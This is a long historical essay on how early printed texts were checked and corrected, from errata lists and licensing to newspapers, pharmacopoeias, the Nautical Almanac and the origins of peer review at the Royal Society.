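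Most of these weaknesses came together in a famous failure, Froben's 1515 edition of the works of the Roman philosopher Seneca, edited by Erasmus of Rotterdam. Buyers could read on the title page that Erasmus had corrected every error, or at least a great many, and that the text was now perfect enough to correct their own conduct. But Erasmus was away from Basel when the printers finished the book. Beatus Rhenanus, an excellent scholar, oversaw the work in his place and complained that it had overwhelmed Froben's staff corrector, Wilhelm Nesen. Rhenanus caught many errors by clever guesswork, including some of the worst, which the printing house itself had introduced, but the finished text was still full of others. The edition also included a forged exchange of letters between Seneca and Saint Paul.

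Rhenanus took the blame, and everyone agreed that the edition was unsatisfactory, but Erasmus had to wait until 1529 for a new one, which still included the forgeries in a separate section. For fourteen years, the faulty text was the one that carried the name of Europe's best-known scholar. Anyone who had bought it had to pay again for the better one.

### Slips, new leaves and errata lists

One way to correct an error found after the run was to print the right word on a slip of paper and paste it over the wrong one. According to The Collation, a King James Bible of 1613 had "Judas" instead of "Jesus" in a verse of Matthew's Gospel. In the Folger Library's copy, a slip covers the error, and the edge of a second *J* still shows beside it.

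To correct a longer passage, the printer could produce a new leaf, and the binder would cut out the old one and attach the new one to the stub. This worked only if someone made the swap. One owner of Richard Flecknoe's epigrams bound the old leaf and the new one together, so his copy has pages 79 and 80 twice and still includes a poem that was meant to be removed.

An errata list was cheaper than either, since the printer could correct dozens of faults on one page and leave the rest of the work to the buyer. The first lists appeared in Italy in the late fifteenth century, according to Repo (2018), in *Errors and Corrections*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku. Printers elsewhere adopted them more slowly. Da Costa (2018), in *Negligence and Virtue*, finds hardly any errata notices in English-language books from before the late 1520s. She also finds that they spread because writers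 and printers saw their value for marketing and persuasion, not because printers had become more vigilant. Evangelical writers, the religious reformers of the day, played a large part. An errata list works as advertising because it shows the buyer that somebody has looked for faults.

Some errata lists tried to be complete. The 1523 edition of Erasmus's *Adages* has a page and a half of corrections, some 350 to 400 for about 800 pages of text. Other authors and printers apologised in general terms, listed a few serious mistakes and asked readers to deal with the rest. In a psalm book of 1640, readers were invited to correct the listed faults and any others they noticed.

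Many readers made at least some of the corrections they were asked to make. An owner of Flecknoe's book changed "company" to "presence", as the list instructed, but did not copy out two further lines that the list added to a poem. A few readers did far more. The Newberry Library has a copy of a book of verses by the grammarian Mancinelli in which the printer repeated one page and left out another. In some copies the printer altered the mark at the foot of the repeated page, which hid the mistake without correcting it. The reader of the Newberry copy could repair the text only because he found another edition to compare it with. He wrote the two missing articles into a margin near the front and left a note asking later readers not to blame the author.

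### What Repo measured

Repo's thesis is one of the few attempts to count the errors in errata lists. She took 80 English books with such lists, ten from each of eight points between 1529 and 1700, and divided the number of listed errors by the number of pages. The rate ranged from 0.01 to 1.07 errors a page, and 64 of the books had fewer than one listed error for every five pages. Only six came close to or exceeded the rate in Erasmus's 1523 list. The highest rate was in a 484-page religious work of 1600, which implies a list of more than 500 corrections.

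The average for each period lies between 0.14 and 0.26 listed errors a page, and Repo sees a gradual decline from a peak around 1530. This is weak evidence that printing improved, because each period has only ten books and a single one can move the average a long way. One book of 1529, with 1.01 errors a page, accounts for about 0.1 of its period's average. A more basic problem is that Repo counted only the errors that someone listed. A short list may mean that the compositor and corrector worked carefully, or that nobody looked very hard for errors afterwards, and she says she cannot tell which from her data. She also selected only books with a list, and most books had none, so her figures do not describe English printing as a whole.

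The lists show what kinds of mistake people thought worth correcting. Most of her examples are single letters, such as "wondefull" for "wonderfull". Others reverse the meaning of a sentence. Readers had to change "It is all togither" to "It is not all togither" in a book of 1575, and "could not make" to "could make" in one of 1700. An author of 1551 asked readers to replace "sacrament" with "remembrance", which meant something very different in the arguments of the time over Holy Communion.

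Some entries are authors' revisions rather than corrections of the printer's errors. In the religious work of 1600, several entries expand or rewrite the author's sentences. The totals therefore overstate the number of errors the printer made.

### What an errata list could not do

Readers could use an errata list only if they could find the places it referred to. In 1544 Johannes Schöner published observations by Regiomontanus and his patron Bernard Walther, with two facing pages of corrections at the end. San Diego State University's *Scripta Clarissimi Mathematici* reconstructs the numbering of the leaves in that book. Three different leaves are numbered 57, and a leaf numbered 73 stands where 37 should be. Schöner told readers to correct the leaf numbers before entering any other corrections, but he gave the wrong leaf for one entry and the wrong side of the leaf for another. His list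 also missed some of the printing errors. Nobody seems to have checked the list as carefully as the text, and a reader who follows a mistaken entry can introduce an error into a correct page.

An errata list also reached only the copies that the printer still had when he printed it. If a reader wrote to the author about a new error a year later, no one could tell the hundreds of people who already owned the book. The printer usually did not know who they were, because so many copies had gone to other booksellers by exchange. The correction had to wait for the next edition, if there was one.

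An errata list also could not include a fault that nobody had noticed. The author or corrector who compiled it usually worked from the same manuscript as before, so he was better at finding the compositor's slips than mistakes already in the manuscript. An author who had misunderstood his subject compiled his errata with the same misunderstanding.

### Editions sold as "newly corrected"

A new edition could correct these errors for the next buyer. O'Doherty writes that publishers commonly presented new editions as freshly corrected and free of their predecessors' faults, but sees little reason to think this was always true. The 1675 edition of a religious textbook by Lancelot Andrewes was advertised on its title page as "purged" of "many thousands of errours". Mancinelli's printers kept advertising his diligence as a corrector after he died.

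They had good reason to exaggerate. A buyer had to compare the old and new editions line by line to test the words "newly corrected". Few can have done so, and the reprint of *The Faerie Queene* shows that a printer could leave uncorrected even the errors that an earlier printer had listed.

Some corrected editions were still real improvements. The Swiss naturalist Conrad Gessner kept revising his major work on animals after he published it, correcting his descriptions and pictures as better information and drawings reached him. He was checking whether the book was accurate, not only whether it was printed faithfully. Such work depended on an author who cared enough to continue, people who sent him evidence, and a printer willing to set the book again.

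The Paris printer Robert Estienne backed up his claims before he sold the book. He employed ten correctors from ten countries and hung their corrected sheets in the street outside his shop, with a reward for anyone who found a mistake. O'Doherty suspects that this was partly publicity, and points out that it is easier to spot one or two surviving errors than to remove the thirty or forty that were there at first. But Estienne could still change the type when a passer-by found an error.

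## Licences, banned books and the reputation of newspapers

Within about fifteen years of Perotti's appeal to the Pope, church authorities began examining books, but for heresy rather than the kind of error that had angered him. They were deciding whether to permit a book, and kings and city councils soon did the same.

### Licensing before 1695

In 1479 Pope Sixtus IV gave the University of Cologne power to punish people who printed, sold or read heretical books. By 1486 the Archbishop of Mainz, who ruled Gutenberg's city, had appointed scholars to approve German translations before anyone could print or sell them. He also persuaded Frankfurt's city council to help him inspect the books on sale at its fair. Many printers and booksellers ignored these early controls (Robertson, *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*, 2009).

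A licenser could refuse a manuscript that a local printer brought him, but he had no power over books printed abroad. Rulers therefore also published lists of banned titles. Henry VIII drew one up in 1529 because controversial works kept entering England from the Continent. Theologians in Paris issued the first continental list in 1544, and Rome published its first Index of banned books in 1559.

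| Year | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1479 | Sixtus IV gives the University of Cologne power over heretical books |
| 1515 | A church council in Rome requires a bishop's approval before printing |
| 1529 | Henry VIII bans a list of books in England |
| 1557 | Queen Mary grants a charter to the Stationers' Company of London |
| 1559 | Rome publishes its first Index |
| 1586 | A decree confines English printing to London and the two universities |
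| 1637 | A second decree limits the number of master printers and presses |
| 1641 | Parliament abolishes Star Chamber, the royal court that enforced both decrees |
| 1643 | Parliament brings licensing back |
| 1662 | The Licensing Act renews the system, with a gap from 1679 to 1685 |
| 1695 | The Act expires for good |

In England the system depended on the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers and booksellers. Its charter gave members a monopoly on the trade, and in return they helped the Crown find seditious books. To publish a book, a stationer took the manuscript to a licenser, usually a clergyman, who read and signed it. A warden of the Company then approved it, which established that the stationer owned the text. The clerk charged four pence to enter the title in the Company's register, with the names of the owner and the licenser.

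Historians disagree about who wanted this arrangement. Ada Palmer, in Clearer Thinking's *Content moderation and its dis-content-moderators* (2022), says the Company played on fear of Catholic pamphlets to win a censorship law that would pay it to do the policing. Robertson thinks it hardly matters who made the first move in 1557, since both sides gained. In 1583 the Company's wardens asked the Bishop of London to stop a printer from setting up in Cambridge. They insisted that they were not speaking for their own profit and said a press so far away would endanger church and state. They were probably motivated by both profit and concern for church and state.

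Palmer also mistakenly told the Dwarkesh Podcast that England had no systematic censorship when John Milton wrote *Areopagitica*, his defence of a free press. English licensing was already decades old, and in 1644 Milton was attacking Parliament's decision to bring it back.

### What licensers read for

An accuracy check would have been useful for Conrad Gessner's book on animals, which he kept correcting as better evidence reached him. In the book, Gessner thanked the people who had sent him drawings and called them "learned and excellent". According to Palmer, the Roman Inquisition, the Pope's tribunal against heresy, required the book's owner to cross out those words when they described a Protestant. The rest could stay, including the Protestant's name and, for example, a picture of a lizard and everything Gessner wrote about it. Gessner also refuted the vegetable lamb, a sheep growing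 on a stalk that Europeans imagined after hearing of cotton, but whether he was right made no difference to the censor.

Palmer thinks the crossings-out were meant to teach readers not to admire Protestants. Readers saw black lines on page after page, and an owner who had to ink the lines in himself was reminded several hundred times.

Licensers in England also read for religion and politics. Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667) passed, even though its charismatic Satan argues like a republican. Palmer says the licenser objected only to a line about astrology. Milton's early biographer John Toland says the objection was to an eclipse that "perplexes monarchs", so the licenser's concern may have been political.

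In eighteenth-century France, Palmer says, raiders searching an illegal bookshop cared little about Voltaire and Rousseau but were furious to find treatises by Jansenists, members of a strict Catholic movement. When Rome ordered Paris to burn the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work of the French Enlightenment, officials who liked it carried it to the fire but burned a Jansenist book instead. Both cases suggest that censors paid most attention to the quarrels of their own day.

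Some defenders of licensing claimed that it protected the truth. In 1651 William Ball told Parliament that false principles in print could deceive the understanding as counterfeit money deceives the eye, and that governments should therefore control printing as they controlled coining. An official could weigh a suspect coin and test its metal, but licensers had no such test for most of what they read, and the law did not require them to find one. After licensing ended, an author on trial for seditious libel could not defend himself by proving that what he had written was true. In 1704 Lord Chief Justice Holt held that no government could survive if people were free to give the public a bad opinion of it.

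Licensing may have helped accuracy indirectly. A registered book had a known owner, so an author or buyer knew whom to blame for a bad text, which partly solved the piracy problem that Johns describes. But the register had many gaps. At least 148 books with genuine licences are missing from it for 1676 alone, and in the early 1690s somebody tore out several leaves, apparently to make it easier to pirate another stationer's books. Palmer knows of inquisitors who, after Galileo's trial, repeated the experiments in books sent to them, but they were unusual. They are the reason she jokes that the Inquisition invented peer review.

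There were also too few licensers for the amount of print. Roman censors constantly complained that they had no money or staff and that Protestant books were overwhelming them. English officials saved effort by leaving harmless books alone. Robertson cites the historian Michael Treadwell, who found that under the 1662 Act the government seems to have prosecuted people for unlicensed books only when it also considered the books seditious. A bookseller could therefore publish an inaccurate navigation manual without a licence and probably never be prosecuted.

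### Suppressed books and protected printers

It is hard to say how many works were suppressed by licensing. The book historian D. F. McKenzie went through the records of Parliament, the government and the Stationers' Company for 1641 to 1700 and found about 400 books that the authorities had treated as suspect to some degree. That was 0.4 percent of the 100,000 titles and editions he estimated were produced in total. He concluded that fear of the courts had almost no effect on the trade's economy.

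Robertson searched more kinds of record, including trial transcripts, and counted separate editions of the same banned book. He found at least 2,500 suspect titles and editions, equal to about 2.75 percent of the roughly 90,600 surviving ones. He adjusts for lost books and lost records at the same rate, so the adjustment doesn't change the percentage. His printed working uses 2,300 at one point, which would give 2.5 percent. Either figure is six or seven times McKenzie's.

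Even the higher figure leaves out books that nobody dared to write or print. After Galileo's trial, Descartes withdrew a treatise he was about to publish and spent years making it more acceptable to the Church. In 1639 Sir Henry Wotton ended a letter to his nephew by saying that he lived so near the Star Chamber that his pen shook in his hand. Writers had reason to be afraid. Thomas Delaune went to prison for a 1684 book defending Protestants who refused to join the Church of England, and he, his wife and their two children died there within fifteen months.

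Robertson tries to measure this effect by comparing output before and after the Act expired. British presses produced an average of 992 titles a year between 1662 and 1679, 1,536 between 1691 and 1694, and 1,896 between 1695 and 1700. The final 23 percent increase fits his argument that licensing had held the press back. But the larger increase of 55 percent came before the Act expired, and he attributes much of it to the revolution of 1688–89. Some of the growth after 1695 may have continued this earlier trend.

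The end of licensing had a clearer effect on the number of printers, because the law had limited it directly. London had about 45 printing houses in 1695 and close to 70 ten years later, and printing outside London grew even faster. The Stationers' perpetual rights in individual books outlasted licensing and kept restricting the supply of print for most of the eighteenth century. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses early printing laws to warn legislators who want new rules for AI that such laws tend to protect established firms.

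Bans could also make a book more attractive. In 1642 the House of Commons ordered the burning of a collection of speeches by Sir Edward Dering. A gentleman from Kent complained that he could have bought it for 14 pence the night before and could no longer get it for a crown (60 pence).

### Pamphlets and the first newspapers

Censors found pamphlets much harder to control than books. Printers liked them because a long book might occupy a press for six months before it earned anything. Palmer says the same shop could use a second press to print a few pages on what everyone wore at a royal wedding and be selling them two days later. Many pamphlets were anonymous, so a printer could deny printing one. Printers also employed the people who carried news between cities, and usually learned that the Inquisition had convicted them before its officers arrived. Palmer says the Inquisition never managed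 to arrest a printer. The English government did catch some, and it executed John Twyn in 1664.

Readers had few ways to judge whether a pamphlet was true. Palmer's favourite pamphlet is about a doctor from Padua who seduced his maid, murdered her and his wife, and ate the maid's heart before God punished him. A buyer could not tell whether the doctor had existed.

In Palmer's account, the newspaper solved this problem. A publisher who sold news every week under the same title had a reputation to protect, because readers would stop subscribing if they caught him printing nonsense. When newspapers began to contradict one another, the *Gentleman's Magazine* compared their reports. She sees each new kind of publication as a way of checking the one before.

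A rough calculation shows why regular publication might have made printers more careful. Some seventeenth-century readers paid about two pence a week for a newspaper, or 104 pence a year. If a publisher prints an exciting falsehood and sells 100 extra copies, he takes in another 200 pence. If the story drives away two subscribers for a year, he loses 208 pence. The printer of an anonymous pamphlet has no subscribers to lose, and he already has his money when the buyer learns the truth.

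This works only if readers discover the falsehood and can take their money elsewhere, and if the publisher depends on that money. Pettegree's *The Invention of News* (2014) gives reasons to doubt all three conditions.

He does agree with Palmer that newspapers were partly an answer to unreliable pamphlets. In the Middle Ages people had judged news by the person who brought it, and trusted a friend's spoken report more than an anonymous written one. Printed pamphlets separated news from the person who brought it, and their sellers had every reason to exaggerate. But Johann Carolus of Strasbourg, who started the first newspaper, had a more ordinary motive. He sold handwritten newsletters, and in 1605 he began to print them because copying them out took too long. After twelve issues, he asked the city council for a monopoly because he expected others to copy the idea.

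The dry, cautious style of newspapers also came from these newsletters, which professional newsmen in Italy had been sending to rulers and merchants since the sixteenth century. The newsmen marked important rumours as unconfirmed, and clients often waited for a second or third report before acting. Printed newspapers kept the habit. In the oldest surviving newspaper in English, from December 1620, readers learned that accounts of a great battle near Prague differed and that they would have to wait for the next post to be certain.

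Subscribers often could not tell when a report was false. The battles were far away, and each item was only a sentence or two long, with no explanation. Even someone close to an event might never find out what had happened. When Protestant soldiers captured Neuss in 1585, Herman Weinsberg, who lived nearby in Cologne, heard twelve different accounts of how they had got in. He questioned eyewitnesses and decided that the truth might never be known.

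Many readers also could not switch newspapers if they disliked the one they had. In 1631 Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister of France, gave Théophraste Renaudot the sole right to publish newspapers in the kingdom. France had close to 20 million people and more than thirty towns with established printers, but for years it had only one weekly newspaper, Renaudot's *Gazette*. Renaudot praised the king without restraint. When Louis XIII's health was failing in 1642, everyone at court knew, but the *Gazette* did not report it.

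Some publishers did not depend on their readers for income. Pettegree finds that early newspapers often survived on a discreet subsidy from the local prince. One politician or another secretly paid Daniel Defoe for much of the time he was writing his *Review* in early eighteenth-century London. Sir Robert Walpole, who became prime minister, dealt with critical newspapers by buying them. A publisher with income like this could afford to lose subscribers over a false story, as long as he did not annoy his patron.

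Newspapers also took more than a century to become part of everyday life. Publishers founded them in more than twenty German towns within thirty years, but many soon closed, and readers used to pamphlets found them dull. The handwritten newsletters were still selling in the second half of the eighteenth century. Their customers paid a great deal, could choose between several services, and might lose a cargo or a war by believing a false report. Reputation seems to have worked best in that small and expensive market, where it had begun before anyone printed a newspaper.

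### The *Gentleman's Magazine* and its limits

Edward Cave started the *Gentleman's Magazine* in London in 1731, and it was the first periodical to call itself a "magazine". It came out monthly, and Cave advertised it chiefly as a digest for people who had no time to read every paper, though Palmer describes it as a weekly guide to what each newspaper had reported, where they disagreed and who was right. A reader who saw several reports side by side could still notice contradictions that a subscriber to one paper would miss.

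But comparing newspapers, like comparing manuscripts, could not reveal errors they shared, and publishers often took their reports from the same postal routes or from one another. Renaudot's rivals complained that his *Gazette* was little more than a translation of foreign papers. If five London papers had copied the same false letter from Vienna, an editor comparing them would have found no discrepancy.

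Complaints about the press continued. In 1714 the essayist Joseph Addison lamented that printing served "to scatter Prejudice and Ignorance through a People" (quoted by Bunk, an American history website). In *Spreading the News* (2024), Jordan Taylor, a historian of early America, describes the colonists as navigating "a sea of contradictions" even as newspapers multiplied.

London had 27 newspapers in 1788, ten of them dailies. An essay quoted in ArtsJournal's *Fake News In Historical Context (We’ve Dealt With This Before)* places the peak of false and half-false news in eighteenth-century London. "Paragraph men" collected gossip in coffee houses, wrote a few sentences and handed them to a printer, who often set them in the next free space in the column. Some did it for money, and others to help or harm a politician or a play. Competition let dissatisfied readers switch papers, but it also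 gave publishers a reason to print quickly.

### A witch-hunting manual and the spread of trials

The harm caused by printed falsehoods can seldom be measured, but the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches") offers a chance to do so. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, published this manual for witch-hunters in about 1487. He taught that witches were conspirators in league with the devil and told magistrates how to investigate, torture and convict them. Kramer printed the book with a papal bull against witchcraft and an endorsement from theologians at the University of Cologne, which had received its powers over heretical books eight years earlier. Historians dispute how much of that endorsement was genuine, but buyers had little reason to doubt it.

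Sociologists have tested whether the *Malleus* helped to spread witch trials, using records from 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire between 1400 and 1650. For each city and year, they noted whether the city held its first witch trial and how many editions of the book had come out anywhere in the previous ten years. They also accounted for the city's distance from the places that printed the book, recent trials in neighbouring cities, its trade connections, and its exposure to religious war, bad weather and weak government.

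On average, about one edition had appeared in the previous ten years. When nearly three had appeared, the odds of a city holding its first trial were about 30 percent higher. But the starting odds were low. About a quarter of the cities held a trial at some point in these 250 years, or roughly one first trial for every thousand years that a city spent without one. A 30 percent increase raises that to about 1.3 per thousand years.

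The evidence that the book caused the increase is suggestive at best. If reading it led magistrates to hold trials, cities near the presses should have started sooner, but the sociologists found no such pattern. Their result therefore rests on timing alone. In any given year the count of recent editions was the same for every city, so anything else that changed across the region in those decades could produce the same association. Printers may also have reissued the book because witch-hunting was already popular, though only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489. The data leave out villages and small towns and do not show how many copies printers sold or who read them.

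Cities were more likely to start witch trials when nearby cities had recently done so, and well-connected trading cities were more likely to start them than isolated ones. A cautious council could take a neighbouring town's trials as evidence that the threat was real. But if both towns had learned about witches from the same book, they shared its error, and their agreement confirmed nothing. A trial was also a poor test of the book's claims, because a magistrate who followed Kramer's advice could torture a suspect until she confessed to what Kramer had described.

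## Official reference texts, learned societies and peer review

Cities and states adopted official drug handbooks called pharmacopoeias, partly because a wrong drug recipe could also kill people. They required apothecaries, who made and sold medicines, to follow them. Governments later issued official tables for sailors, and learned societies began to screen scientific papers before printing them. The people who checked these texts usually examined something narrower than whether the text was true.

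### The London Pharmacopoeia of 1618

In Elizabethan London, two apothecaries could make up the same prescription differently because they used different books. According to the *Short Historical Account of Dispensatories, or Pharmacopœiæ*, they were often unsure whether to follow the German authority Cordus, the French authority Fernel, or somebody else. Physicians probably had to name the book on each prescription. They pointed out that Bologna and Antwerp already had their own handbooks. Elsewhere in Italy, apothecaries wrote cheap handbooks in Italian for one another. According to *Pharmacy, Testing, and the Language of Truth in Renaissance Italy*, Girolamo Calestani published one in 1562, and the Duchy of Parma and Piacenza made it the official text in 1667.

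London's College of Physicians first discussed a handbook of medicines in 1585 but thought the work too burdensome, according to *When I use a word . . . The 1618 Pharmacopoeia Londinensis* (Aronson, 2018). The College resolved to prepare one in 1589, let the project lapse in 1594 and took it up again in 1614. The *Pharmacopoeia Londinensis* appeared on 7 May 1618, and King James I ordered every apothecary in the realm to follow it. The physicians had collected recipes from earlier authors, such as Galen, and often kept the author's name on the recipe. They could enforce the book because they had held the power since 1540 to inspect apothecaries' wares and destroy defective ones.

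The Royal College of Physicians of London soon withdrew the first version of its *Pharmacopoeia Londinensis* and issued a much larger one on 7 December. In the new version's epilogue, the physicians blamed a "hasty printer" who had taken the unfinished work while their president was away. The first version did contain many misprints, but there may have been other reasons for withdrawing it. Aronson cites Clare Fowler, who thinks that Théodore de Mayerne, one of the compilers, sent the printer his own version too early and that the other Fellows disliked it. Aronson adds that the King may also have been displeased, because his proclamation was missing from the early copies. According to both Fowler and the College, the text reached the press before the Fellows had finished with it. They replaced it within seven months, while Froben's customers had waited fourteen years for a better Seneca.

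The handbook's main purpose was to make medicines uniform, which the historian George Urdang, cited in Tobyn's *Contested Medical Knowledge* (2026), identified as the purpose of a pharmacopoeia in the modern sense. An inspector who knew the recipe could check a shop's fidelity to it, but could not learn from the book whether the medicine worked. On the title page of the December version, the physicians promised that daily experience had confirmed the remedies, which included a linctus of fox lungs, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *A ‘weapon dressed as a book’*.

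Nicholas Culpeper, who had trained as an apothecary, translated the handbook into English in 1649 and added his own criticisms. He warned readers about recipes he considered dangerous and objected that some measures were too vague. One was the pugil, the amount a person can pick up with a thumb and two fingers, which he called "as various as men's fingers are in length". So two apothecaries could follow the same official recipe and make different medicines.

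Culpeper also explained what the medicines were for. The College had left this out so that untrained people could not use the book to practise medicine. Its worry had some basis, since Culpeper had to add a warning that the oils and plasters were for the skin and not for eating.

The physicians paid little attention to Culpeper's criticisms when they issued a new edition in 1650, and not only for medical reasons. He was practising illegally in London and had called them proud and domineering. The handbook also gave them power over the apothecaries, who had won a society of their own in December 1617. The Royal College of Physicians acknowledges that the handbook helped it regain some of the control it had lost. An outsider who found a real fault therefore had to persuade people who saw him as a threat to their authority.

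Enforcement was still incomplete two centuries later. In an 1815 letter, *Upon the Evil Practices of Sundry Druggists*, a correspondent complained that druggists departed from the College's formulas and used published criticisms of the handbook as an excuse. Edinburgh and Dublin had introduced their own official handbooks in 1699 and 1807. A single British Pharmacopoeia replaced all three in 1864.

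### Calculating the *Nautical Almanac* twice

In the 1760s the British government took responsibility for a set of navigational tables. Astronomers had worked out that a sailor could find his longitude by measuring the angle between the moon and a star, then looking up the time at Greenwich when the moon would stand at that angle. Every four minutes of difference between Greenwich time and his local time meant he was one degree of longitude east or west of Greenwich.

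This method was much more sensitive to errors than finding latitude from the sun. The moon moves against the stars by only about half a degree an hour, so an error of one minute of arc in the table made the sailor's Greenwich time wrong by nearly two minutes. Near the equator, that shifted his calculated position by about 27 nautical miles, compared with one nautical mile for the same error in a table of the sun's declination. Regiomontanus's lunar positions, which could be wrong by two-thirds of a degree, would have misplaced a ship by more than 1,000 miles.

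Nevil Maskelyne tested the method on a voyage to St Helena in 1761, using the work of the German astronomer Tobias Mayer. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *How did astronomers including Nevil Maskelyne help solve the longitude problem?*, his longitude was 1½ degrees out when the ship anchored. Dead reckoning, in which sailors estimate position from speed and direction, was out by as much as 10 degrees. But the arithmetic took hours, so Maskelyne wanted people on land to do most of it in advance. He became Astronomer Royal in 1765 and planned the *Nautical Almanac* within months. The figures for 1767 were ready to print by the end of 1766, which is probably why some accounts date the first almanac to 1766 and others to 1767.

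In those days a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Maskelyne hired two computers to calculate the tables for the first half of the year and two others for the second half. A fifth person, the comparer, checked their results for errors. *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes how comparers oversaw the computers' work, which was eventually done up to a decade in advance.

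Suppose a table has 10,000 figures and each of two human computers gets one in 200 wrong, or about 50 slips each. If they work independently, the expected number of places where both are wrong is 10,000 × 1/200 × 1/200, or 0.25. The comparer can find nearly all of the 100 or so slips by looking for places where the two tables disagree, and he only has to recalculate those. A printer's corrector who read the same proof twice had no second, independent version to compare it with.

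As with manuscripts, comparing the tables worked only if neither computer had copied from the other. According to History of Information's *Computing the "Nautical Almanac", Called the "Seaman's Bible"*, the almanac's computers lived in different places, which must have made copying harder. But they used the same lunar theory and the same instructions from Maskelyne, so an error in either would have appeared in both tables, and only someone who compared the moon's predicted position with the sky could find it. Maskelyne's voyage and James Bradley's earlier observations at Greenwich were accuracy checks of this kind.

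The system was harder to maintain than to set up. By 1793 the computers were so far ahead in their work that the Board of Longitude, the government body that paid them, suspended it for more than four years. Mary Edwards, one of the computers, received £34 for the lost time, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*. When the comparer Malachy Hitchins died in 1809, Edwards began comparing six months of tables while still computing the other six.

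Baker and colleagues find that the work seems to have suffered after Maskelyne died in 1811. By the time of the mathematician Charles Babbage, the tables were notorious for their errors, which gave him a reason to design machines to calculate them. Parliament reorganised the almanac in 1818, and it got a new superintendent in 1831. Sailors had relied on a procedure that could get worse without the printed book looking any different.

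### The Royal Society's journal, from one editor to a committee

Babbage also attacked the Royal Society of London over how it chose papers for its journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*. Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, started the journal in 1665, and many accounts mistakenly trace peer review back to him. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, blames this error on an influential 1971 paper by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton.

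The best evidence against them comes from the Society's own archives. *The Royal Society and the prehistory of peer review, 1665-1965* (Moxham and Fyfe, 2017) shows that the journal was Oldenburg's private business. He worked hard to find enough material, drawing on letters from scholars across Europe, and only occasionally asked for other people's opinions of it. The Society tested experiments and argued over reports at its weekly meetings, but those discussions did not decide what Oldenburg printed.

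After Oldenburg died in 1677, the Society's secretaries edited the journal for 75 years. Most readers assumed the Society endorsed it, which left the Society open to ridicule. In 1751 John Hill, an actor, apothecary and botanist whom the Society had refused to elect, published a mocking review of the journal's papers going back to 1665. One paper described how hunters in Ceylon caught waterfowl by wading up to their necks with a clay pot over their heads and pulling the birds under by the feet. Hill solemnly proposed a series of increasingly absurd improvements to the method.

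The editor died suddenly soon afterwards, and in 1752 the Society took over the journal. It gave the work to a Committee of Papers, made up of its governing Council. The committee met about every six weeks, read abstracts of the papers and voted by secret ballot. Under the rules, members could not discuss a paper before voting, so that no one person could sway the rest. They could ask a fellow who knew the subject for advice, but the minutes record only five such requests between 1780 and 1815.

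Other societies already used specialists more regularly. In 1731 the Edinburgh Medical Society told readers that it sent each paper to the members who knew most about the subject, without telling the author who they were. This looks much like modern refereeing, though the society promised only that the papers it printed would be useful.

The London committee promised even less. From 1752 to 1957, the Society printed a notice at the front of every part of the *Transactions* that it would never give an opinion "as a body" on any subject. The committee chose papers because they were important, unusual or well presented, and the authors remained responsible for "the certainty of the facts". Around 1800 the Society published about 65 percent of the papers read at its meetings. Much of the filtering happened earlier, because the Society would hear a paper only if a fellow vouched for it. This kept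 out obvious nonsense such as designs for perpetual motion machines.

### Written reports from the 1830s

In 1830 Babbage and another fellow, the physician Augustus Granville, published separate attacks on the Royal Society. Babbage printed the report of a reform committee that wanted enough time to examine papers carefully. Granville argued that science had become so specialised that a committee of 21 could not judge papers on every subject.

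The following year, the scholar William Whewell suggested that two fellows write and sign a joint report on each paper and that the Society publish it. He tried this with the mathematician John Lubbock, but they disagreed so strongly about the first paper that they had trouble writing anything both would sign. According to the Royal Society (2023), Samuel Hunter Christie and John Bostock did agree on the importance of a paper by Michael Faraday, and the Society made their report available with it.

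In November 1832 the Society's president, the Duke of Sussex, announced that it would accept a paper for the *Transactions* only after at least one Council member had examined it and written a report. Within a year the Society dropped both the joint verdicts and the published reports, but it kept the written reports as confidential advice, and they survive in a continuous run from 1832. The Society now dates its invention of refereeing to that year, though Moxham and Fyfe suspect that spoken advice had been common before.

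From the middle of the century, two referees usually read each paper, one after the other, because copying out a long manuscript took so much work. The first often sent his report on with the manuscript, so the second knew what his colleague thought. His agreement was therefore weaker evidence than matching results from two human computers working on the *Nautical Almanac*.

### What the referees were judging

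Referees for the *Transactions* mostly praised a paper for its scope, originality and significance. By the 1850s the Society published only about 30 percent of submitted papers in the *Transactions*, and appearing there brought an author prestige. It printed summaries and shorter papers in a second journal, the *Proceedings*, usually without consulting referees. If the Society had thought of refereeing as the way to protect readers from false results, it would have had little reason to exempt the *Proceedings*, which published more papers.

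Long papers with many illustrations were expensive, so from the 1890s the Society also asked referees whether an author could shorten the text or use fewer pictures, and from 1907 it told them the estimated cost. Baldwin finds that referees in the 1840s and 1850s were expected to warn the editor about anything embarrassing, but not necessarily to judge whether the findings were true.

Moxham and Fyfe write in *What was the function of early peer review?*, a shorter essay from the University of St Andrews, that nineteenth-century referees did point out faulty logic and errors of fact. So refereeing could make papers more accurate, even though neither the Society nor its referees offered publication as proof of accuracy.

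Referees could also reject a correct paper. In 1845 they turned down one by John Waterston that anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's work on the kinetic theory of gases, which uses the motion of molecules to explain how gases behave. The paper stayed in the Society's archive until Lord Rayleigh, then its secretary, published it in 1892. Rayleigh concluded that a learned society naturally hesitates to print work of uncertain value, so an unknown author with a speculative idea should publish elsewhere first.

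Most other journals did not use referees until well into the twentieth century. Commercial journals such as *Nature* had to come out on time, and their editors preferred their own judgement. In 1902 Henry Armstrong, a chemist on the Royal Society's Council, called refereeing "an anachronism". In 1936 the American journal *Physical Review* sent a paper by Albert Einstein to a referee without asking him. Einstein was furious and told the editor he would publish it elsewhere.

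After the Second World War, governments paid for far more research, and editors could no longer handle all the papers themselves. In the 1950s, board members of the American journal *Science* complained about refereeing hundreds of technical papers and began sending them to outside experts. Baldwin argues that this workload explains why journals used more referees but not why scientists came to treat refereeing as essential, which she connects to American politics. In 1975 Congress held a hearing on how the National Science Foundation reviewed grant applications, after three politicians accused it of wasting public money on frivolous research. One of them wanted the foundation to publish its referees' names and reports. Scientists defended the system as indispensable to science, partly to keep politicians from choosing which projects to fund.

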